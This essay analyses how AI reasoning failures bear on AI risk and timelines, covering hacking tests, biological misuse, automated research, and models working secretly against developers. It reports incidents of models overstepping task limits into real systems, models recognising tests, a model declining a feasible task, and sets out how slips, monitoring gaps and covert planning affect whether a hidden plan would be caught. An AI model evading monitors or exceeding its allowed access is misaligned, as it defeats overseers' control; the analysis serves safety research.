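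Andrej Karpathy's reasons are more relevant. Asked in October 2025 what was holding back coding agents, the former OpenAI researcher answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, quotes him to support its view that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as its co-authors expected. Both positions are about reliability in real work, and they imply a slower trend but not necessarily a limit. Later data can confirm or refute that trend.

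### Do perturbation tests enter any forecast?

No published timeline model appears to take perturbation results as an input. The AI Futures Project's model uses time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Brittleness can affect all three indirectly, since an AI system that breaks on unfamiliar code saves engineers less time and earns its developer less money. A forecaster who uses these measures has therefore already counted part of the evidence, and should adjust less for new evidence of brittleness than the two-timeline calculation suggests.

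There also appears to be no published test of whether aggregated forecasts, such as the community medians on the website Metaculus, moved after the Apple study of June 2025. Such a test would compare the change in the weeks after publication with the usual drift, but it would be hard to separate the study's effect from that of other AI news that month. The nearest evidence is Lifland's revision of July 2025. The argument about the study was still fresh, but he did not include the study among his reasons for the revision.

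Brittle reasoning results could still affect timelines through the adjustments that forecasters make by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, thought the group's model was too confident and lowered his probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One of his reasons was that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour in AI systems might hold back the gains in coding. His cuts are roughly equivalent to adding an 11% to 14% chance that some obstacle missing from the model prevents an Automated Coder until after 2035. A demanding failure on a reasoning test would add the most information about such an obstacle, because a trend line can't reveal it before it slows progress.

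## Which abilities does AI risk depend on?

AI risks depend on different abilities, so a reasoning failure can matter a lot for one risk and hardly at all for another. A model that reasons unreliably can still be dangerous as a hacking tool, because it can keep trying, and success is often immediately clear. Unreliability protects much more against an AI system that secretly works against its developers for a long time, since a single mistake could expose it. Automating AI research and helping with biological weapons fall somewhere in between.

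### Four questions to ask about a danger

Four questions usually settle whether a reasoning failure matters to a given danger.

1. Can the system use tools? A failure at long calculations counts for little if a short program gets round it.
2. Can it retry and check its results? A system that can recognise a success needs only one.
3. What does one undetected error cost it? An error that the system fails to notice may waste an hour or wreck the whole plan.
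4. Must it handle situations unlike its training? If so, failures on unfamiliar problems matter more.

"The system" includes anyone using the model. A criminal can correct a model's mistakes and supply judgement it lacks, but an AI acting against its developers probably has no one to do this.

| Danger | Tools | Retrying and checking | Cost of an undetected error | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
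| Cyberattack | Yes | Usually easy and fast | Low, unless defenders are watching | Sometimes |
| Help with biological weapons | For planning, but a person does the laboratory work | Slow and expensive | High, especially for a novice | More for new weapons than for known ones |
| Automation of AI research | Yes | Easy for measurable results, hard for judgement | Usually wasted work | Often |
| AI acting against its developers | Yes | Hard once someone has noticed | Possibly the whole plan | Usually |

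### Why retries matter

If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

The model in the middle row would score a harmless-looking 5% on a test that allows one attempt per problem. But some tests of hacking ability count retries. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes an exercise if any of 16 attempts succeeds, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The model that scored 5% would pass 56% of the time under that rule.

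The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt and passed others every time. Suppose a 5% success rate means that a model can always break into one system in twenty and never into the rest. An attacker who tries one chosen target a hundred times then has only a 5% chance of getting in, while one who tries a hundred different targets still has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one. Repeated attempts therefore help criminals who will accept any victim more than spies who want one particular network.

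The attacker also has to recognise a success. Suppose a model suggests 100 possible flaws in a program and 5 are real. If a reviewer accepts all 5 and a tenth of the other 95, only about a third of the accepted suggestions are real flaws. If a quick test can show whether each suggestion is right, the 95 wrong ones take almost no effort to rule out.

A failed attempt can also let defenders shut the attacker out for good. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance d of failing in this way. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability s / (s + d). If s is 5%, that probability is 83% when d is 1%, 50% when d is 5%, and 20% when d is 20%.

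A secret plan might have 100 steps and fail if any one of them goes wrong. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, the plan's chance of success is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. For an even chance of success, the failure rate would have to fall to 0.7% per step. In the hacking case, 5% was the chance that each attempt would succeed, so the project was almost certain to succeed, with only a 0.6% chance that all 100 attempts would fail.

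### Cyberattack

The best public tests of AI hacking show that a model can fail often and still be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

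An attacker with a 30% chance each time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the attacker could keep retrying. If defenders noticed every failed attempt and locked the attacker out permanently, the chance would stay at 30%. The quality of the defence therefore matters about as much as the quality of the model's reasoning. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had network access, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

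In June, Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and separated finding software flaws from writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. At writing exploits, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of model use at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

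Finding software flaws and exploiting them are connected skills because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is probably better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Such better checking makes all the model's other attempts more useful. A test that rewords school problems would not detect this improvement.

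Hacking can also require new ideas, and cryptography provides evidence about whether AI can produce them. HAWK is a proposed method for digital signatures, meant to withstand quantum computers, that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody uses HAWK yet, so the attack put no one at risk.

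Claude made serious misjudgements along the way. One copy dismissed the central idea of the HAWK attack as infeasible, and the attack survived because a second copy kept working on it. In a separate project on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude at first declined to try because it thought progress was impossible. Anyone who had stopped after that first session would have recorded a reasoning failure. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems too early, Claude reorganised the search and eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack works only on a weakened version of AES, with 7 rounds instead of 10, and is still completely impractical.

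Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers, neither of them an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because people can run it from start to finish and see whether it recovers the key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptographer's blog, draws the same distinction and adds that a computer-checked proof helps with the harder cases, but often only after an expert has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. The difficulty of checking attacks like the one on AES does little to protect security, since criminals mostly want attacks that run, and a model can check those by itself.

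In December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. But both companies are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. They have withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the models did alone.

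People still contribute a lot to AI hacking. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests, based on early users' experience, that the next phase may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their results. That is a reason to expect fewer attacks by AI systems acting alone, but a model's lapses in reasoning shouldn't reassure us much, because a competent user can catch them.

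### Help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are harder to develop by trial and error. A model can help someone read and plan, but a person has to do the laboratory work. Each attempt takes time and materials and may attract attention. Experiments can also fail for many reasons, so the person may not be able to tell which piece of advice was wrong.

Suppose a project depends on 20 independent pieces of advice, and each has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 36%. If the user notices and corrects half of the errors, that rises to 60%. Experts would notice more of the errors, but they need less help. Novices need the most help and are least able to tell good advice from bad, so unreliability gives the most protection where a model might otherwise make the biggest difference. A second model's opinion would help a novice less than one might expect, because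 when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

The abilities needed also depend on whether the weapon is new. Help with a known weapon draws mainly on existing knowledge, so a model's trouble with unfamiliar problems offers little protection. Creating a new one would take original research. Models have now done original research in cryptography, where they could test their ideas on a computer within hours, but laboratory experiments give slower and less certain feedback.

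Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates the threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its risk estimate for known weapons, though no higher than "low", after disclosing an eleven-month gap involving its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The estimate rose because of a failed safeguard rather than a new ability.

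A forecaster can therefore learn more about this danger from evidence about safeguards than from another perturbation test, though that evidence can also be ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that its updated models would trigger 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Customers had complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. From that figure alone, a forecaster can't tell whether the filters have become more accurate or let more through.

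Direct evidence on how much models help with biological work is hard to get. Researchers can test hacking on a computer in hours, but a realistic test of biological assistance needs volunteers to work in a laboratory for weeks or months, using harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. By the time the results are out, developers have usually released better models. A written exam of a model's knowledge is much quicker, but it doesn't measure whether a novice could use that knowledge.

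### Automation of AI research

Models doing AI research have plenty of tools and many chances to retry. They can test whether a change to a training program makes it faster, and a wrong idea usually wastes only some computing time. A poor choice of research question is harder to detect, because it may look reasonable for months and then lead nowhere. Research is also full of unfamiliar situations, as *General Reasoning in LLMs* stresses.

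AI already does much of this work at Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September, estimates that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

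The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the 26% figure would be too high. The jump since February is probably more reliable evidence than the 26% itself, if any bias in the ratings stayed about the same.

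Models do best on the parts of research that someone can check. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and solved nearly all of the benchmark fifteen months later. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the faster improvement METR found at Anthropic also concerns "well specified tasks".

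Judgement is improving too, though from a lower level. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is fast progress for five months, but a long project contains many such choices. METR's more recent attempt to have models design useful evaluations failed, which also suggests that models are still weak at deciding what is worth doing.

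A system can speed up a job without doing all of it, because people can keep doing the parts it does badly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is of the same quality and length as before, Kwa calculates, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both estimates could be right, since overall progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does.

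Brittleness therefore slows the automation of research without preventing it. Failures add most to the danger from automated research when they affect work that people can't easily take back from AI, and current models are weakest at the work people still do. Odd failures should matter little to a forecaster who expects AI to speed up research by two or three times, but much more to one who expects AI to run research with no people involved.

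### AI acting against its developers' wishes

Eggsyntax's remark about coups and meetings fits this danger best. A system with a secret plan would have to behave normally under observation, hide its preparations and choose the right moment. It could not safely practise against the people monitoring it. The relevant abilities in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview include opaque reasoning (thinking that people can't read), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

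Few reasoning tests measure these abilities, but some come close. Sinha and colleagues found that models that could not write out their reasoning soon lost track of a running total. A system with the same weakness would probably have to write down any complicated plan, giving its developers a chance to read it. Forecasters would learn more about the danger of hidden plans by testing how far new models can plan without writing than by giving them more tower puzzles.

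Published risk assessments rely on limits like these. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine oversight in secret. It lists as limitations that the models might be better at this, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and based only on Anthropic's report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well.

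Limited ability is fragile protection. Developers are working hard to make models more reliable for customers, and the same progress would make a secret plan more likely to succeed.

An unreliable system might still escape notice if monitoring is weak, because a slip exposes a secret plan only if someone sees it and understands it. If the chance of a slip is 5% per step and people catch one slip in ten, the chance of getting through 100 steps undiscovered is (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^100, or 61%. If people catch every slip, the chance is 0.6%. This assumes the slips don't spoil the plan in some other way.

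In August, Anthropic's real-time monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions by AI agents, according to IT之家. Another system flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Automated checks may catch most of the serious slips in the rest, but nobody outside the company knows what fraction they would catch, and the calculation above depends heavily on that number.

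Some harmful actions need neither a long plan nor secrecy. In a risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) considered its evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would require long, highly reliable work while evading detection, but less reassuring about harms that could result from one-off actions. Events in 2026 supported that distinction. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking test run by AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual hacking safeguards were off.

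METR studied the most capable models inside four AI companies in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running by itself without people knowing. Starting such a group is much easier than keeping it going while people search for it. Failures on long tasks are better evidence about whether agents could keep a rogue deployment going than about whether they could start one.

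Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. The estimate depended more on how models behaved when given real access than on whether they could solve a reworded puzzle.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what precautions it will take once its models reach certain levels of ability, called thresholds. The thresholds that developers have reported approaching or crossing are based on what a model can do in the world, so a model can cross one while still failing simple tests. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get access to its strongest hacking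 abilities at first, according to Axios. The same model was still doing poorly on some ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard setup that month, so someone relying on those games would have had no warning of its hacking ability.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on how much AI is speeding up that research. In August, the company judged that its models had not reached this threshold, but it was less confident than before because they now score near the maximum on its best tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

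A test that models still fail would be valuable because a test they have mastered can't show how far they are from the next threshold. But it would have to test something like research. A model's failure to read text down the columns of a grid doesn't show how far it is from that threshold.

AI risk can depend as much on human oversight as on what models can do. In a February 2026 risk document, Anthropic judged serious harm very unlikely in an illustrative case where models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. Brittle reasoning results support only the first of these conditions. Heavy human review becomes harder to maintain as companies hand more work to models, whatever the models score on reasoning tests.

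The International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence by experts from many countries, has also shifted its coverage towards what AI systems do in practice. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the 2025 edition discussed AI hacking largely as a hypothetical danger, while the 2026 edition covers real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups. "Semi-autonomous" matters because people could make up for some of the models' weaknesses in those attacks.

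### Which test failures matter most?

The table rates five common failures by how much each should reduce concern about a danger. The ratings are judgements based on the four questions, not measurements.

| Failure | Cyberattack | Help with biological weapons | Automation of AI research | AI acting against its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long algorithms by hand | Very little | Very little | Very little | Some, if it must plan without writing |
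| Letter puzzles | Very little | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Distraction by irrelevant facts | Little | Some | Some | A lot |
| Losing track over long tasks | Some | Some | A lot | A lot |
| Failure to learn from experience | Little | Some | A lot | A lot |

Letter puzzles, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", are probably the least informative about AI risk. They are hard only because models read tokens rather than letters, and a line of code gives the answer. The Tower of Hanoi is probably just as uninformative when a model can write a program to solve it. Long calculations without tools matter mainly as a clue to how much a system could work out without leaving a written trace.

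Distraction matters more because a tool won't necessarily fix it. The models that Qu and Gomes tested often chose the wrong operation after reading a tempting but irrelevant remark, and a calculator would not have corrected that choice. If a model gets distracted during a hacking attempt, the attempt usually just fails, and the next one can start afresh. A novice asking for laboratory advice might include a misleading detail and never notice its effect on the answer. Distraction would cause the most trouble for a system with a secret plan, because security teams plant decoys, such as fake passwords, that raise an alarm when used.

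Models' tendency to lose track during long tasks matters for all four dangers, and time horizons measure it better than perturbation tests do. This weakness offers the least protection when an attacker can divide the work into short pieces and check each one. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, so a person who could take over after step 22 would have had only ten left. A model carrying out a secret plan has nobody to take over for it, and in a research project a person can help only if somebody notices that the model has lost track.

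Failure to learn from experience may be the most important weakness for the two dangers that unfold over months. A model's trained parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it has to keep whatever it learns in its context or its notes. Good record-keeping can help a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Unlike a research assistant, which can keep such records openly, a system plotting against its developers would have to keep them where its developers don't look.

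## Can brittleness raise risk as well as lower it?

Yes. Brittleness may delay dangerous abilities, which lowers risk, but it also causes accidents when people rely on a system that fails unexpectedly. If models handle unfamiliar problems badly, the good behaviour that developers train into them may also break down in unfamiliar situations. With illustrative but reasonable numbers, the added risk from accidents and lost good behaviour cancels nearly all the benefit of the delay. That benefit also lasts only as long as the failures do. Outside reviewers who judge the risk from current models to be low rely heavily on those failures.

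### Accidents where people rely on a model

People stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, so a brittle model can do more damage than an obviously bad one. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and its wary users catch 90% of those errors, so 1% of its answers are wrong and unnoticed. A better model gets only 2% wrong, but its users are less careful and catch only half of the errors, which also leaves 1% wrong and unnoticed. If people use the better model for ten times as many decisions, they will have ten times as many accidents.

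In medicine, for example, high test scores can lead people to trust a model too much. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and kept the 68 questions where it was. Six models answered both versions of these questions, reasoning step by step. The table shows the results for three of them.

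| Model | Right on the originals | Right on the altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 points |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table assign these losses to the models differently. The endpoints of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so the researchers also seem to have calculated them from 74 questions instead of 68. Neither error changes the overall result.

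Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But the altered questions are also a different task, because a model has to reject every specific answer on the list, whereas on the originals it can choose the most plausible option. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how much harder people would find the altered version. DeepSeek-R1's drop is also close to what chance could produce. If it got six questions wrong only in their altered form and none wrong only in their original form, the probability of a split that lopsided arising by chance would be 3%. If the split were seven to one, the probability would be 7%.

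The cause matters less to a patient. If a doctor asks a model to choose between four diagnoses that are all wrong, the question resembles the altered one, and a model that picks a diagnosis anyway may reinforce the doctor's mistake. Similarly, when commercial models were given impossible arithmetic problems, they usually calculated an answer.

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Those questions kept their right answers, though, so the scores don't show whether these newer models still have the weakness. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* tested five models, including o1-preview, on a medical physics exam. Each averaged above 80% when the researchers only shuffled the answer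 options, but all did considerably worse when "None of the above" replaced the correct option. This supports the finding of Bedi and colleagues, but o1-preview dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show how current models would do. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' study, lost the least accuracy, which is some reason to expect their successors to do better.

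*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) contrasts language models with Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo spent more than a decade on development and first opened its service in sunny suburbs with new roads laid out on a grid. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. Developers of AI agents have done roughly the opposite, releasing very capable systems before making them reliable. Skorburg thinks this gap between capability and reliability protects us from an AI takeover for now, but expects it to close, mostly because people will rebuild their work around what AI can do. Skorburg worries more about that slower change than about a rebellion.

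AI developers can also trust their own test setups and checks too much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, including the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A model can cause this kind of harm without a secret plan, because attacking a real system does real damage even if the model believes it is a practice target.

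Risk estimates can leave out accidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's analysis of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, which he thinks makes it too narrow. He sees mostly incidental harm, including some corruption of OpenAI's training process, in the events at OpenAI that led to its agents hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He also relays AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that an AI system with no bad aims could carelessly train another system that has them.

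Gary Marcus doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but he wants governments to regulate them. Counting accidents as part of AI risk also explains how he can hold both views. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That May he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide release, much as drugs do, and that an agency should monitor them afterwards. If companies are putting unreliable systems into hospitals and infrastructure, that unreliability is a reason for such safeguards even if AGI is far off.

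### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Safety training is further training that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Nobody can rate answers in every situation, so developers depend on good behaviour carrying over to situations the training did not include. Researchers use perturbation tests to study the same problem in reasoning. Losing an ability in unfamiliar conditions makes a model less dangerous there, but losing good behaviour while keeping the ability makes it more dangerous.

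*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. The paper also notes that current safety training focuses on short interactions, so it does little to discourage bad behaviour that emerges over long ones. This is a serious gap because agents now work for hours.

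*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes using reinforcement learning to train models on beneficial traits, aiming for a general inclination rather than habits for particular tasks. The trained models showed "meaningful alignment generalization", behaving better in contexts beyond the training. The two results are compatible because they come from different training methods. Together they suggest that the breadth of safety training matters, and that developers shouldn't assume good behaviour in chat will transfer to agents.

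Even very good generalisation can leave many failures. If agents behaved badly in one action in ten million (an illustrative figure), the roughly one billion actions that Anthropic monitored in August 2026 would include about 100 bad ones. Most might be trivial. The danger depends on whether the rare situations where training fails are also the ones where a model can do the most harm.

Researchers disagree about how much of the total risk comes from such cases. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, gives about a 90% chance that current models try to do what developers and users want on the vast majority of inputs. If so, he gives an 80% chance that this will remain true of the first superintelligences, or 72% for both. He still thinks misalignment would have more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because of what such systems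 would do on the remaining inputs. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt says he thinks most of the risk comes from AI systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, but he adds that systems that rarely have bad goals make it more likely that we end up with ones that always do.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) writes that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he is still very worried about future ones. A good record so far is weak evidence of how safety training will work on much more capable systems.

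One reply is that developers can keep training a model on data from real use, so that its training comes to cover the conditions it meets. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the shift from training to deployment less worrying for this reason. Continued training should work well for small, frequent mistakes that somebody notices, but it can't undo a disaster that happens the first time a model meets a new situation.

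The same paper treats undetected errors in safety research done by AI as a greater concern. Developers might train a model to predict the results of alignment experiments, which people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to predicting whether another model will scheme once deployed, which people can't check. If the skill doesn't carry over, developers could release a dangerous system because they trusted a confident but wrong answer. A model with no harmful goals can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe by being unreliable.

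### Why failed and passed tests both mislead

A model with uneven strengths and weaknesses is hard to judge from a few tests. When it fails a test of a dangerous ability, the cause may be poor elicitation. OpenAI tripled a model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, and Claude first declined to attempt the attack on AES that it later found. An evaluator who had stopped at the first result would have underestimated both models.

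The size of this error depends on how often the test misses an ability the model has. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a model without it always fails the test. A failure then lowers the probability to 17% if the test misses the ability 20% of the time, but only to 33% if it misses the ability half the time.

A pass can mislead in the other direction. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. The passes alone would have made it look better at research than it was. But the tests also included too few hard tasks to put an upper limit on what it could do. METR concluded,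 partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

When a test measures behaviour, passing is the reassuring result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better behaved or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its assessments, but Mowshowitz thinks it undermines them much more if the model is dangerous. That is the case the assessments most need to detect.

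A model looks safer than it is when it has a hidden ability or behaves well only in tests. Passing ability tests can make it look more dangerous than it is, but a developer deciding whether to release a model should worry more about underestimating the danger.

### Safety arguments that rest on limited ability

In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from misaligned models mainly because of the models' limited abilities. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

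The review was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

A simple product shows why the reason for a low estimate matters:

risk = P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Take two illustrative models, each with a 10% chance of trying if it is able to cause a catastrophe.

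1. The first has only a 2% chance of being able to do it, but weak safeguards give it a 50% chance of success if it tries. The risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%.
2. The second has a 40% chance of being able to do it, but strong safeguards cut its chance of success to 2.5%. The risk is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.025, which is also 0.1%.

If better training then makes both models certainly able, the first risk rises to 5% and the second only to 0.25%. The original estimates were identical, but the first depended almost entirely on the failures lasting. (More capable models would probably get past safeguards more often too, so the second figure may be too low.)

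The failures may not last long. METR published its review 97 days after the date that Anthropic's risk report covers. If METR's time horizons were still doubling every 89 to 131 days, the best models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.1 times as long by the end of that period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

METR had already relied on models' limited abilities in earlier reviews. METR (2025) thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low because of experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) would probably have rejected the company's "very low" rating for Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's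 evidence alone, which included a staff survey where the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the rating because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the research.

A lack of known incidents is also weak evidence of safety if nobody has searched thoroughly for them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and based part of its confidence on weeks of use without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered the fourth of its hacking incidents, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It occurred during a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't overturn METR's conclusion about ordinary use, but it had gone unnoticed for months.

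In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment very hard to shut down, but expected them to get substantially better at this in the coming months.

Several safeguards can also depend on the same weakness. Anthropic concedes that many of its claims about misalignment would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, including the claim that a model attempting serious harm would probably get caught. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, a model would have to think about the plan a lot before succeeding even once, and monitors would notice at some point. A model that could plan without writing much down would weaken that argument. Someone who counted limited ability and monitoring as independent protections would therefore be too confident.

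### Adding up the three effects

An example with made-up numbers can combine all three effects. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to take control from humanity by 2040, and a 25% chance that it will do so if it can. That makes the chance of takeover 10%. They also see a 2% chance of a major accident by 2040, defined as a failure of AI that people relied on that causes at least a thousand deaths. New evidence then suggests that models will stay brittle for longer than expected.

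| | Before the evidence | Delay and more accidents | Safety training also less dependable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to take over by 2040 | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| Takeover, if able | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Takeover by 2040 | 10% | 8% | 9% |
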